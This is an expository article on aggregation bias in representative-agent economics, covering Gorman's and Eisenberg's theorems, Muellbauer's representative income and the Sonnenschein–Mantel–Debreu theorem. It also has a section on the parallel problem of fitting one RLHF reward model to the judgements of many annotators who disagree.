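# Representative-agent aggregation bias in economics and what it implies for reward models fitted to many people

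## Fitting one agent to the choices of many people

A representative agent is a single imagined decision-maker whose choices stand in for the combined choices of a population. Versions of the idea go back at least to the 1880s, and in many modern macroeconomic models one "representative consumer" represents the spending and saving of a whole country. Such a model can fit the totals and still be misleading. Economists speak of aggregation bias when a model fitted to pooled data gives a different answer from the individuals, or from a correctly computed average of them. Developers of AI systems take a similar step when they collect judgements from many people and fit a single scoring function, called a reward model, to all of them.

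In a two-person economy, A and B each earn 100. A spends 20% of income on food and B spends 60%, so together they spend 80 out of 200. An economist who fits a single consumer to these totals gets a food share of 40%, which matches neither person. The fitted consumer can still predict total spending correctly. If the price of food doubles and both people keep spending the same fractions of their income, total food spending stays at 80, as the fitted consumer predicts.

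If 50 of income moves from A to B, total income is still 200, so the prediction is still 80. But A now spends 10 on food and B spends 90, for a total of 100, although neither person's tastes have changed. The error of 20 is the amount transferred, 50, times the difference between the two food shares, 0.4. Moving 50 from B to A instead would produce an error of the same size with the opposite sign. The old totals could not have revealed this problem, because two people who each spend 40% of their income on food would have produced the same totals.

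A new representative consumer can be fitted after the transfer, but it differs from the earlier one. *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation* (Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, 2024) builds on a 1961 result which guarantees that a representative consumer exists whenever each person's budget shares stay constant as income grows and the division of income stays fixed. In the food example, this consumer's food share is the average of the two people's shares, weighted by income. Before the transfer the weights are equal, so the share is 40%. Afterward the weights are one quarter and three quarters, so the share is 50%, which gives the correct food spending of 100 out of a total income of 200.

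Utility is a number attached to each bundle of goods, higher for bundles the person likes better. A demand function gives the affordable bundle with the highest utility for any prices and income. An Engel curve shows how much of a good the person buys at each income when prices are fixed. The marginal propensity to consume is the share of one extra unit of income that the person spends on a given good. For food, it is 0.2 for A and 0.6 for B. Both A and B have homothetic preferences, meaning that their budget shares do not change as they get richer. The budget shares of most real households do change. The Engel curve is named after Ernst Engel, who found in surveys of Belgian working-class families that the share of the budget going to food falls as income rises. *Engel Curves* (Lewbel, 2006) reports that the pattern has since been found in most economies and periods.

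For total demand to ignore who has the money, everyone must have the same marginal propensity to consume each good, as Maffezzoli (2015) shows in the lecture notes *Aggregation*. Otherwise some transfer will change the total. (The economist W. M. Gorman worked out in 1953 which preferences meet this condition, and they form a narrow class.)

### Predicting purchases and measuring welfare

So far the fitted consumer has been used only for prediction. Economists often use it to measure welfare too, and they have separate names for the two uses. A positive representative consumer is a utility function that reproduces aggregate demand at every price and total income under consideration, with no claim about anybody's welfare. A normative representative consumer does the same and also measures how well off the group is.

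The second role requires much more than the first. The formal definition in Oyama's *Aggregate Demand* (2025) starts from a rule that divides total income among the consumers and a social welfare function, which combines everyone's utilities into one index of the social good. The representative consumer is normative, relative to that function, only if the rule divides income in the way that maximises the index at all prices and all levels of total income. In effect, someone must already have redistributed income until no further transfer would raise the index. Few economists would describe an actual country that way. Jerison (2023), in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*, shows that a representative consumer can exist even when no social welfare function makes the income distribution optimal. It may even prefer one situation to another when every actual consumer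 prefers the reverse, a case known as Pareto inconsistency.

Welfare judgements can also go wrong in a less dramatic way. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev imagine a market with two goods in which consumers always spend a total of 1 on the first and 2 on the second, whatever the prices. A government is considering tariffs that would change the prices from 1 and 64 to 32 and 32. If the consumers are all alike, each spending a third of their budget on the first good, the tariffs hurt them by the equivalent of 1.5 out of a total income of 3. Suppose instead that there are two consumers, one with an income of 1 who buys only the first good and one with an income of 2 who buys only the second. The first loses a little under 1, but the second's money goes twice as far, a gain worth 2, so the tariffs produce a net gain. The two populations buy the same total quantities at every price, so an economist could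 not learn from any amount of market data whether the tariffs help. The representative consumer predicts demand perfectly in both populations but gets the sign of the welfare change wrong in one of them. The price changes in this example are enormous, and adding up gains and losses in money is a contestable way to measure welfare.

### Kirman's four charges

*Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) is the fullest critique of the representative agent, but it also gives a fairly sympathetic account of why macroeconomists adopted it. Economists believed they had a good model of the individual, as someone who does the best they can within a budget, and they wanted to build their models of whole economies on it. They also wanted the economy to have a single equilibrium, meaning one set of prices at which supply matches demand in every market, and they wanted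 it to be stable, so that the economy would return there after a disturbance. If a policy could lead to several equilibria, it is hard to tell what the policy does by comparing the equilibrium before it with the equilibrium after. The demand of one textbook consumer guarantees both properties, but the summed demand of many such consumers need not have them, and treating the whole economy as one consumer assumes this difficulty away.

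Kirman thought the representative agent's drawbacks far outweighed its benefits, and wrote that it "deserves a decent burial". His essay makes four criticisms, which are best considered separately because different kinds of evidence bear on each.

The first objection is that the representative agent has no plausible formal justification. People who each maximise utility may not behave, as a group, like one person maximising utility, and a group can behave like a single maximiser even if its members are not maximisers. A group of maximisers does behave like a single one under certain conditions, such as when everyone has identical homothetic preferences, or when their homothetic preferences differ but each person's share of total income stays fixed. A and B met the second condition until the transfer. Kirman considers these conditions so special that few economists would find them believable.

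Even when a representative consumer fits, it may respond to a change of policy differently from the people it represents. This is the second charge, which the food example illustrates. Policies often affect some people more than others, and many are designed to. One of Kirman's cases comes from a study by Kupiec and Sharpe of margin requirements, which limit how far investors can buy shares with borrowed money. These rules constrain only some investors. Kupiec and Sharpe could construct one representative investor for the market before the rules and another for the market after them, but the two differed, and an analyst who kept using the first would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how the rules affect price swings.

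The third objection applies even if the representative's choices match the group's both before and after the change. The representative's preferences may still be the reverse of everyone's, as in Jerison's cases, so economists can't conclude that a policy is better because the representative consumer prefers it.

The last charge is that when data contradict a model with a representative agent, we can't tell from the test whether the fault lies in the theory of behavior or in the assumption that one agent can stand for everyone. Kirman's best example is a puzzle about American consumption. Under the permanent income hypothesis, people set their spending by the income they expect over the long run. Changes in income tended to last, so a single consumer who followed the hypothesis should have reacted strongly to them, yet total consumption moved much less. Many economists took this as evidence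 against the hypothesis. But Clarida built a model with people of different ages, each of whom obeyed the hypothesis and saved for retirement, and total consumption in the model was about as smooth as in the data. The hypothesis may therefore be right, and the puzzle may have come from treating the country as one person.

These charges are not equally well supported. A single counterexample proves that a representative consumer *can* disagree with everyone. But Kirman's claim that the approach leads to conclusions that are "usually misleading and often wrong" is about frequency, and a handful of theorems and chosen cases can't establish it. Later work suggests that, at least on policy, whether the approach misleads depends on the question. In *Fiscal and Monetary Policy with Heterogeneous Agents*, Auclert, Rognlie and Straub (2025) review a decade of models that replace the single household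 with many unequal ones. In these models, monetary policy and tax-financed government spending have much the same effect on the economy as a whole as they do in the standard model, but government spending financed by borrowing is far more expansionary.

### One reward model for many annotators

Developers want a language model to give helpful, honest and polite answers, but nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. People are much better at recognising one, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard version in three stages. Developers first train the model to imitate answers that people have written. They then show people, called annotators, pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt is a question about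 who is president of South Africa. One response names Jacob Zuma, and the preferred one names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source.

From a large collection of such comparisons the developers fit a reward model, a function r that gives every response y to a prompt x a numerical score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

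If the scores are equal, there is a 50% chance that an annotator picks y. If y scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and at two points it is about 88%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the observed comparisons as probable as possible.

In the third stage, the developers train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. This stage can turn small differences into large ones. At the theoretical optimum, training multiplies each response's starting probability by an exponential of its score, and a setting called the tilt strength controls how steep the exponential is. A score difference of 0.3 corresponds to annotators splitting about 57 to 43. If two responses start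 out equally likely and their scores differ by that much, a model trained with a tilt strength of 10 would produce the favoured response about 20 times as often as the other. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that aggregation errors which look minor in the reward model can grow in training.

The Bradley–Terry formula has terms for a prompt and two responses, but none for the annotator. As Liu and colleagues point out, it implicitly assumes that all annotators choose by the same mechanism. Disagreement then counts as noise around a shared standard. But disagreement can also come from heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences in what people prefer, and pooled comparisons can make the two look identical. If 100 annotators each compare a short answer with a long one, and 75 always prefer short answers while 25 always prefer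 long ones, the short answer wins 75% of the time and its score ends up about 1.1 points higher. If all 100 instead wavered, each picking the short answer three times in four, they would on average produce the same data and the same scores. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) models this averaging explicitly by giving each annotator their own utility for each response and fitting one reward to the average of their choice probabilities.

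This is close to what the economist did with A and B. The reward in the first group describes someone who mildly favours short answers, but no one in the group has that mild preference. If the mix changes to 50 and 50, the gap between the scores falls to zero, though no annotator has changed their mind. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, identifies the Bradley–Terry model as a binary logit, a standard tool for studying individual choice in economics. Both fields therefore apply a model of how one person chooses to the pooled choices of many. Rawat argues that the resulting score in the AI case depends on how developers sample the comparisons, how they model the labels and which loss they minimise, so it is not a neutral "human preference". Halpern and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, this score ranks responses in the same order as the Borda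 count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

An economist can use a representative consumer to forecast food spending without drawing conclusions about welfare. Developers using RLHF can't set welfare aside in this way, because the last stage of RLHF maximises the fitted score. Liu and colleagues therefore see the main statistical challenge as deciding what the reward model should estimate. It could estimate average utility (the mean value of each response across people), the utility of a particular subgroup, or a separate score for every user. Sparse and conflicting comparisons may not contain enough information to recover any of these.

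## Theorems on when a group's demand is that of one consumer

A representative consumer is most useful if its demand matches the group's total demand at all prices, however money is distributed within the group. Giovanni Antonelli set out conditions for this in a privately circulated manuscript in 1886. According to HET Website's *Giovanni Battista Antonelli, 1858-1944*, his work stayed obscure until the 1940s, and W. M. Gorman and A. Nataf each found the aggregation result again in 1953. Most later theorems start from Gorman's version and relax some part of it.

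### Gorman's parallel lines

Suppose that total food spending depends only on prices and total income. If one member of the group gets an extra unit of income, total food spending rises by that person's marginal propensity to consume food. If someone else gets the unit instead, total income is the same, so the rise must be the same too. At given prices, then, everyone has the same marginal propensity. It also can't change as a person gets richer, because it must stay equal to the propensities of other people whose incomes haven't moved. So each Engel curve is a straight line, and for any one good the lines are parallel:

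x_i(p, y_i) = c_i(p) + m(p) · y_i

Here x_i is person i's demand for the good, y_i is that person's income and p is the list of prices. The intercept c_i can differ between people, but the slope m must be the same for everyone. Brighi and Forni (1989), in *Aggregation Across Agents in Demand Systems*, prove this with calculus. They also show that if each person maximises utility, no further condition is needed for the summed demand to be that of a single utility maximiser.

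Gorman identified the preferences that produce such lines. He worked with indirect utility, the highest utility a person can reach at given prices and income. Everyone's indirect utility must have what economists now call the Gorman polar form, with the same b for all:

v_i(p, y_i) = (y_i − a_i(p)) / b(p)

One can often read a_i(p) as what person i's necessities cost, and b(p) as the price of each unit of utility after that. Roy's identity recovers demand from indirect utility. It gives the demand for a good as minus the derivative of v_i with respect to that good's price, divided by the derivative with respect to income. The income derivative is 1/b. Working out the price derivative and dividing gives, for good k,

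x_ik = ∂a_i/∂p_k + (y_i − a_i(p)) · (∂b/∂p_k) / b(p)

The first term covers i's necessities. The second divides the remaining income among goods, and b is the only function in that term that multiplies income. If b differed between two people, they would spend an extra unit of income differently, so transferring income between them would change total demand. The a_i can differ freely because a transfer doesn't affect them. Summing over people gives the same formula, with total income Y in place of y_i and A(p), the sum of the a_i, in place of a_i. This is the demand of one consumer with indirect utility (Y − A(p)) / b(p).

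Suppose two people have demands of this form. At current prices, the first spends 10 + 0.4y on food and the second spends 30 + 0.4y, where y is income. With incomes of 100 each, they spend 50 and 70, a total of 120. If the second gives 40 to the first, they spend 66 and 54, which is still 120. If food currently has a price of 1, these numbers fit preferences under which the first person buys about 16.7 units of food as a necessity, the second buys 50, and each spends 40% of any remaining income on food. If the price of food then rises by half and incomes are back at 100, the two spend 55 and 85. The representative consumer, with an income of 200, needs about 66.7 units, which now cost 100, and spends 40% of the remaining 100 on food. That makes 140, the same as the two people's combined spending.

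The formula in the example also fails at low incomes, since it would have the second person spend 46 on food out of an income of 40. It works only while the first person has at least 16.7 and the second at least 50, and these minimums rise with the price of food. Gorman accepted such minimums. An economist who wants the result to hold at every income down to zero has to drop the intercepts, because a person with no income can't spend anything. Everyone's budget shares are then identical and don't depend on income, so the whole group must share one homothetic preference. HET Website states Antonelli's theorem in this form. *Equilibrium in closed constant-function market maker economies* (2026) recently found the same condition for automated exchanges that trade two assets according to a fixed formula. A representative agent can reproduce every total holding only if all the agents share one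 homothetic preference. Otherwise the total depends on how the assets are distributed among the agents.

Because Gorman's condition allows intercepts, it is compatible with Engel's finding that food takes a smaller share of richer households' budgets. For example, the first person above spends 50% of an income of 100 on food but 45% of an income of 200. The condition excludes any curved relationship between income and spending, and therefore any good that people start buying only above a certain income. Lozada (2023), in *The Perils of Antitrust Econometrics*, therefore considers it hopeless for narrowly defined goods such as brands of dry cat food, which many households never buy at any income. *Consumer Choice Over Shopping Baskets* (2025) raises a related problem for linear demand curves, a standard choice in models of competition between firms. Consumers with different tastes stop buying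 at different prices, so in general no representative consumer fits their total demand.

These restrictions let Gorman's consumer represent the group after any transfer that respects the minimum incomes. It is also a normative representative consumer. Its indirect utility is the sum of the individual v_i, and a transfer at given prices takes as much from one person's v_i as it adds to another's. So every permitted division of income maximises that sum, and the consumer can't prefer a change that everyone dislikes. Gorman knew this was special. *Aggregation without the aggravation?* (Cherchye, Crawford and colleagues, 2012) quotes his 1976 remark that the merely positive representative consumer is an odd chap, who could easily be "radiantly happy when those he represents are miserable", or the other way round. But using the sum to measure welfare has a drawback, because it counts a unit of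 income as equally valuable whether a rich or a poor person receives it.

The theorem concerns how money is distributed among a fixed group of people. If people with different necessities join, A(p) changes and the economist has to fit the representative consumer again.

### Homothetic preferences and fixed income shares

Few real groups meet Gorman's condition, so economists have looked for weaker ones. One approach is to assume that each person always receives the same fraction of total income. The total then determines every individual income, so total demand depends only on prices and total income, whatever people's preferences are. As Brighi and Forni point out, this makes the existence of an aggregate demand function trivial, but the function need not describe a rational consumer. Eisenberg's 1961 theorem shows that it does when everyone has homothetic preferences, however much those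 preferences differ between people. According to Sandomirskiy and Ushchev, a 1984 result of Jerison's implies that the summed demand of varied people with non-homothetic preferences may not be any rational consumer's demand once total income varies.

Eisenberg defined the representative consumer through an optimisation problem that is usually hard to solve. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev found a much simpler description. With homothetic preferences, utility can be scaled so that doubling a bundle doubles its utility. Let E_i(p) be the lowest cost of one unit of utility for person i, so that an income of y_i buys y_i / E_i(p) units. A standard result then gives i's demand for each good as y_i times the derivative of ln E_i with respect to the good's price. Demands add up across people, so these derivatives, weighted by income, add up too. Integrating gives

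ln E(p) = Σ_i s_i · ln E_i(p)

where s_i is person i's share of total income and E belongs to the representative consumer. In other words, to aggregate the people one takes a weighted average of their log cost functions.

For A and B in the food example, ln E_A is 0.2 times the log price of food plus 0.8 times the log price of everything else, and ln E_B has weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If each function is a point, the representative consumer is a point on the line between them. It is halfway along when incomes are equal, and three quarters of the way from A to B after the transfer of 50. Any shift of income between people with different preferences moves the point.

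The picture also shows how much an economist can learn about people from their total demand. Most points can be written as an average of other points in many ways, each representing a different population, so market data could not distinguish the two populations in the earlier tariff example. Economists often assume a consumer with a constant elasticity of substitution, who shifts spending smoothly between two similar goods as their relative price changes. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev show that when the goods are substitutes for this consumer, exactly the same demand can come from a population in which nearly everyone buys only the good they consider better value, but people disagree about the goods' relative value.

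Some preferences cannot result from aggregating different ones. If a group of consumers with homothetic preferences always buys left and right shoes in equal numbers, whatever each costs, then every member must do so too. Likewise, if the group treats two goods as perfect substitutes, switching entirely from one to the other at a single relative price, then every member has the same tastes.

The representative consumer has the same kind of preferences as the people it represents if the set of log cost functions for that kind is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. For example, people who spend fixed shares of their budgets on each good add up to a consumer who does the same. If all goods are substitutes for each person, they are also substitutes for the representative consumer, and the same holds for complements. But people who treat two goods as perfect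 substitutes at different rates add up to a consumer who buys both. An economist who estimated individual tastes from this consumer's gradual response to prices would wrongly conclude that individuals have a taste for variety.

Sandomirskiy and Ushchev use the same geometry to find the limits of the error in welfare estimates. Economists often measure a price change by its equivalent variation, the change in income that would affect people as much if prices had stayed the same. Among all the homothetic populations that fit a given total demand, the one made up of identical people has the lowest total equivalent variation, so using a representative consumer gives the most pessimistic estimate. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev suggest this may be one reason why quantitative models of trade yield surprisingly small gains. The representative consumer gives the most optimistic estimate under another common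 measure, the compensating variation, which values the change at the new prices. Total demand determines consumer surplus, the area under the demand curve, but with homothetic preferences that area has no simple meaning as welfare.

The tariffs in the earlier example changed prices by a factor of up to 32, and the error is much smaller for ordinary price changes. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev's approximation implies that if no price moves by more than 10%, the highest and lowest possible welfare estimates differ by at most about 0.5% of total income. By comparison, a 10% rise in the price of a good that takes half of everyone's budget costs people about 5% of their income. A gap of 0.5% can still matter for a reform whose gains and losses nearly cancel.

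Assuming fixed income shares rules out transfers and changes in how progressive taxes are. It also rules out many price changes, because prices affect what people earn. Suppose A earns a living by selling 100 units of food at a price of 1, and B by selling 100 units of other goods at the same price. If the price of food doubles, A's income rises to 200. A then spends 40 on food and B still spends 60, so together they spend 100 of their combined income of 300 on food. The consumer fitted earlier, who always spends 40% of income on food, would spend 120.

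*Monodromy of Walrasian Equilibrium Prices* (2026) constructs economies in which people have various homothetic preferences and earn their incomes by selling the goods they own. The preferences can be chosen so that total demand follows a prescribed pattern that doesn't reduce to a representative consumer. The people needn't have strange preferences, and several of them spend equal amounts on every good. Homothetic preferences alone are therefore not enough, and Eisenberg's theorem also needs fixed income shares.

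### Samuelson's planner

In 1956 Paul Samuelson proposed a condition that allows preferences of almost any shape. Cherchye and colleagues write it as the problem of a planner who chooses everyone's consumption:

maximise V(u_1(q_1), …, u_H(q_H)), with total spending equal to Y

Here q_h is what person h consumes, u_h is that person's utility and V is a social welfare function. For any total quantities of goods, the planner can find the division that gives the highest V. That highest V serves as the utility of those totals. The group then buys the affordable totals with the highest utility, as a single consumer would. The planner can achieve the best division by dividing income in the right way and letting people shop for themselves.

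Individual Engel curves don't have to be straight or parallel under Samuelson's condition, because the planner adjusts the division of income whenever prices or total income change. The resulting consumer is normative by construction. The condition is easiest to imagine in a family that pools its income, and economists who study households have applied it there. Even for a family, it is a substantial assumption. Brighi and Forni cite Samuelson himself for the point that a household's demand function is no easier to justify than a whole economy's.

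For a country, the condition excludes nearly every policy meant to change who has what. If a government takes 50 from one person and gives it to another, the planner moves the 50 back, and total demand stays the same. If the government raises the price of heating, the planner compensates those who need the most heat, as far as V requires. In these cases, a forecast based on the representative consumer is right only if a real tax and benefit system makes the same adjustments. The theorem does not cover a policy that breaks the link between prices and the planner's division of income or changes the weights in V.

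Fixed income shares are a special case. In Eisenberg's theorem, the representative consumer's utility is the highest attainable value of a product of individual utilities, each weighted by that person's share of income. If preferences are homothetic, a planner who maximised this product would leave everyone's income unchanged. So Eisenberg's consumer is normative too, but only relative to a welfare function that gives someone with twice the income twice the weight.

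This helps to explain the tariff example, in which the representative consumer lost even though the gains and losses in money added up to a net gain. One person had a third of the income, and the price of the only good they wanted doubled five times. The other had two thirds of the income, and the price of the only good they wanted halved. In the weighted product, five doublings at a weight of one third and one halving at a weight of two thirds have the same net effect as a doubling of everyone's cost of living. The representative consumer therefore loses half of its income of 3, which is the 1.5 in the example. This loss correctly measures the change in the weighted product. The sum of money gains and losses is a different measure, and an economist can't tell from total demand which of the two a government should use.

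### Muellbauer's representative income

In papers from 1975 and 1976, John Muellbauer wanted to allow both curved Engel curves and changes in the income distribution. He let the representative consumer's income depend on how income is distributed, instead of requiring it to be total or average income.

Brighi and Forni explain that this change achieves nothing by itself. If total quantities depend on prices and on some index of individual incomes, each person's demand must be a straight line in some function of their own income. But people's purchases have to add up to what they spend, which forces that function to be linear in income, so the demands must again be Gorman's parallel lines. Muellbauer avoided this by requiring that the representative consumer match the group's budget shares instead of its quantities. If the consumer's share for food is 30%, the group is forecast to spend 30%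 of its actual total income on food. The consumer's own income is used only to determine the share.

Budget shares can now vary with income in a curved way, but they must all vary together. Economists call the general condition generalised linearity. In an important special case the representative income depends only on the distribution of income and not on prices, and within this case is a logarithmic form known as PIGLOG, for price-independent generalised logarithmic preferences. Angus Deaton and Muellbauer built their Almost Ideal Demand System on it in 1980. As *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) sets it out, the system starts from c(u, p), the lowest cost of reaching utility u at prices p:

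ln c(u, p) = α_0 + Σ_i α_i ln p_i + ½ Σ_i Σ_j γ*_ij ln p_i ln p_j + u β_0 Π_i p_i^β_i

The first three terms contain only prices, and together they define the log of a price index P. A good's budget share is the derivative of ln c with respect to the log of its price. Since a person who spends all of income y has c = y, the last term equals ln y − ln P, and the share of good i is

w_i = α_i + Σ_j γ_ij ln p_j + β_i ln(y / P)

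where γ_ij is the average of γ*_ij and γ*_ji. A negative β_i means that the good takes a smaller share of richer households' budgets, as food does. To get the group's share, one weights each household's share by its part of total income. If all households have the same coefficients, only the income term differs between them, so the group behaves like one consumer whose income y_0 satisfies

ln y_0 = Σ_h (y_h / Y) ln y_h

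This is a geometric mean that gives richer households more weight. It equals the ordinary mean if all incomes are equal and exceeds it otherwise.

Suppose two households each spend a share 0.9 − 0.1 ln y of their income y on food. If each has an income of 100, they spend about 88 on food in total. If one then transfers 50 to the other, their incomes become 50 and 150, and total food spending falls to about 85. The representative income rises from 100 to about 114, and the formula gives the correct food share of 42.6% at that income. An economist who used the mean income, which is still 100, would still predict spending of 88.

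Lozada argues that this mistake is common. Economists who estimate the system for antitrust cases seldom have each household's income, so many use the average. This does no harm while all incomes grow at the same rate, because y_0 then stays in a fixed ratio to the average. But it in effect excludes reforms that change inequality, which the theory was designed to allow. Calculating y_0 correctly requires household data, and with complete household data one could estimate each household's demand and add up the results without a representative consumer. One partial remedy, which Lozada takes from work by Mittelhammer, Shi and Wahl, is to approximate y_0 from published counts of households in each income bracket.

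Generalised linearity allows curved Engel curves, but it is more restrictive than that suggests. Suppose that above some income a household's purchases of one brand of cat food level off at a fixed positive amount. The brand's budget share is then proportional to 1/y, where y is income. The condition requires all of the household's budget shares to vary together, so over that range every other share must be a constant plus a multiple of 1/y, which makes every other Engel curve a straight line. Lozada concludes that generalised linearity may be tolerable for broad categories such as food and clothing but is doubtful for the narrow products at issue in antitrust cases.

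The formula can't hold at every income either. In the example above, the food share would be negative at any income above about 8,100. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev note that systems of this kind may describe a rational consumer only over a limited range of prices and incomes. The representative consumer is therefore also unreliable when a policy takes people outside that range.

### More than one income statistic

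Muellbauer's representative consumer needs one number to describe the income distribution. In 1981 Gorman considered demand that depends on several functions of income, each multiplied by its own function of prices. LaFrance, Beatty and Pope (2005), in *Aggregation Theory for Incomplete Systems*, explain that this form is appealing because forecasting total demand requires only the average of each income function across the population. For example, if budget shares depend on ln y and (ln y)², where y is income, the sums of y, y ln y and y (ln y)² are enough.

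Gorman found that utility maximisation severely limits this freedom. The rank of a demand system is roughly the number of independent functions of income it needs. Homothetic preferences give a system of rank one, and the Almost Ideal system has rank two. Gorman proved that no complete system of this type has a rank above three, and that at rank three the income functions must belong to one of three families, built from powers of log income, powers of income, or sines and cosines of log income.

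Arthur Lewbel worked out many of the details of this classification. *Characterizing Some Gorman Engel Curves* (Lewbel 1987) describes every system whose Engel curves are linear in income and in one other function of income. This class includes nearly all the systems economists had until then estimated from aggregate data with explicit attention to aggregation. *The Rank of Demand Systems* (Lewbel 1991) extends the idea of rank to all demand systems and provides a test for it that works on household surveys. Economists had doubted whether any consumer could have the sine and cosine curves, but *An Exactly aggregable trigonometric engel curve demand system* (Lewbel 1998) shows that such demand systems exist. Banks, Blundell and Lewbel added the squared logarithm to the Almost Ideal system, which made it fit household data better.

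With more flexible Engel curves, a single consumer can no longer represent the group. Two income distributions can have the same total income and the same y_0 but different sums of y (ln y)². Their budget shares will then differ, so no single representative income can account for both. In work from 1977 onwards, Lawrence Lau allowed total demand to depend on several statistics of the population and dropped the requirement that it look like an individual's demand. Brighi and Forni describe his conditions as much weaker than Gorman's or Muellbauer's, but the resulting function is no longer the demand of a representative agent.

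Statistics of income alone still can't predict demand when people with the same income have different tastes. A and B each earn 100. Moving 50 from A to B leaves one person with 50 and the other with 150, and so does moving 50 from B to A. Every statistic that ignores whose income it is takes the same value in both cases, yet food spending is 100 in the first and 60 in the second. To forecast the difference, an economist has to record how much income goes to people with A's tastes and to people with B's, and so has to model two consumers.

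## Theorems on aggregate choices that no single consumer would make

When a group meets neither Gorman's conditions nor the weaker ones that followed, its total demand may be one that no rational consumer could have. The usual test is the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who chooses x when y is affordable never chooses y when x is affordable.

Suppose two people, C and D, each have an income of 4 and buy two goods. The prices are first 2 and 1, then 1 and 2.

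| Prices | C buys | D buys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) | (3.2, 1.6) |
| (1, 2) | (1.6, 1.2) | (0, 2) | (1.6, 3.2) |

C's choices are consistent. At the later prices C's earlier bundle would have cost only 2, so C evidently prefers (1.6, 1.2) to (2, 0). C could not have bought (1.6, 1.2) earlier, because it would have cost 4.4. D passes the test in the same way, with the two dates reversed. But the totals contradict each other. C and D have 8 between them. At the earlier prices they buy (3.2, 1.6), although (1.6, 3.2) would cost only 6.4, and at the later prices they buy (1.6, 3.2), although (3.2, 1.6) would cost only 6.4. A single consumer who did this would have to prefer each bundle to the other. (Majority votes among annotators can contradict themselves too, by running in a cycle.)

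The trouble comes from the way price changes make people richer or poorer. When the first good's price halves and the second's doubles, the cost of C's old bundle falls from 4 to 2. C is in effect richer, and spends the gain on the second good. The cost of D's old bundle rises to 4.4, and D responds by giving up the first good. So both of them buy less of the good that has become cheaper. This breaks what economists call the law of demand, under which prices and purchases move in opposite directions:

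(p − q) · (x(p) − x(q)) ≤ 0

Here p and q are two lists of prices, x(p) and x(q) are the purchases at those prices, and the dot means multiplying the two entries for each good and adding the results. The left side is 1.6 for both C and D, so both break the law of demand while satisfying the weak axiom. Giraud and Quah, in *Heterotic Models of Aggregate Demand*, point out that a group can violate the weak axiom even if every member satisfies it, but not if every member obeys the law of demand. The left side for the group is the sum of the members' left sides, so the group obeys the law if every member does. People with homothetic preferences and fixed incomes always obey the law. C and D have fixed incomes, so their preferences cause the contradiction.

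### The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem

In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein asked what total demand must look like if all we know is that each person maximises utility. He, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu worked out the answer for an economy in which people own goods and trade them. A person's excess demand is what they want at the going prices minus what they already own. Each person has textbook preferences and starts with some of every good. If Z(p) is everyone's excess demand added together at prices p, three properties of individual excess demand carry over to it:

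- Z is continuous, so a small change in prices never makes it jump.
- p · Z(p) = 0, meaning that the goods people want to buy are worth as much as the goods they want to sell. Economists call this Walras' law.
- Z(λp) = Z(p) for any positive λ, so only relative prices matter.

No other property of individual excess demand carries over to the total. In Kirman's statement of Debreu's 1974 theorem, for any function with these three properties and any positive number ε, there is an economy of textbook consumers whose total excess demand equals that function at all prices above ε. According to Chiappori and Ekeland (2011), in *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*, Debreu's proof needed only as many consumers as goods, half the number needed in Mantel's proof from the same year.

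Chiappori and Ekeland have a shorter proof, which also makes it easier to see why the theorem needs as many people as goods. Multiplying a person's excess demand by any positive function of relative prices gives the excess demand of some other utility maximiser. Suppose there are two goods, and one person always wants to buy the first while another always wants to sell it. Scaling up the buyer's trades at some prices and the seller's at others can make the total follow any continuous curve. With M goods, the trades that satisfy Walras' law at given prices form a space of M − 1 dimensions. Reaching every point in that space by adding positive multiples of fixed directions takes at least M directions, and so M people.

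The total can therefore violate the weak axiom at almost any prices we choose. The economy may have many equilibria, or a single one to which prices don't return after a disturbance. C and D have fixed money incomes and no goods to sell, so they fall under a slightly different version of the problem. Chiappori and Ekeland solved that version only in 1997, and their result is weaker because it covers only very smooth functions and a small range of prices at a time.

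The total demand of a group with fewer people than goods keeps some of the structure of individual demand. *On Distributional Assumptions in Demand Theory* (Grodal, 1992) explains why. A price change that leaves the cost of someone's purchases the same makes them neither richer nor poorer, and their response to it is well behaved. In a group with fewer people than goods, some price changes have this property for everyone at once, but none do when there are as many people as goods and their purchases differ enough. Economists have found this difference in household data. Consumer theory predicts a certain symmetry between a single person's responses to different prices. Chiappori and Ekeland report that tests strongly reject this symmetry for families of several people but not for people living alone, and that couples' spending fits the looser pattern the theory predicts for two people who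 decide efficiently.

Some economists, including Kenneth Arrow in 1991, concluded from the theorem that rational behaviour has in general no implications for aggregates. Chiappori and Ekeland consider this too pessimistic, because economists can observe total excess demand only where it is zero. Economists can also observe how equilibrium prices change when people's possessions change, and Brown and Matzkin showed in 1996 that the theory does restrict this relationship. Testing these restrictions requires data on what each person owns, because they disappear when only the economy's total possessions are known.

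### Nearly identical people

Mantel showed in 1976 that aggregate choices no single consumer would make can arise even if everyone has homothetic preferences. Gjerstad (1996), in *Multiple Equilibria in Exchange Economies with Homothetic, Nearly Identical Preferences*, notes that the people in Mantel's economies can own goods in almost the same proportions. If the proportions were exactly the same, each person's share of total income would be fixed and Eisenberg's theorem would guarantee a representative consumer, but even a slight difference removes that guarantee.

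Gjerstad proved a companion result for the other classic case, in which everyone has the same homothetic preferences. One of his economies has two people and two goods, and each person owns one unit of a different good. Both people treat the goods as strong complements, but each spends somewhat more on the good they own. Markets clear when the first good costs about a quarter as much as the second, the same amount, or about four times as much. A single consumer who owned both units would choose to keep both at only one relative price. Gjerstad showed that the two people's preferences can be arbitrarily close to identical and still produce several equilibria, although in his examples, the more similar the preferences are, the closer the goods must be to being used in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

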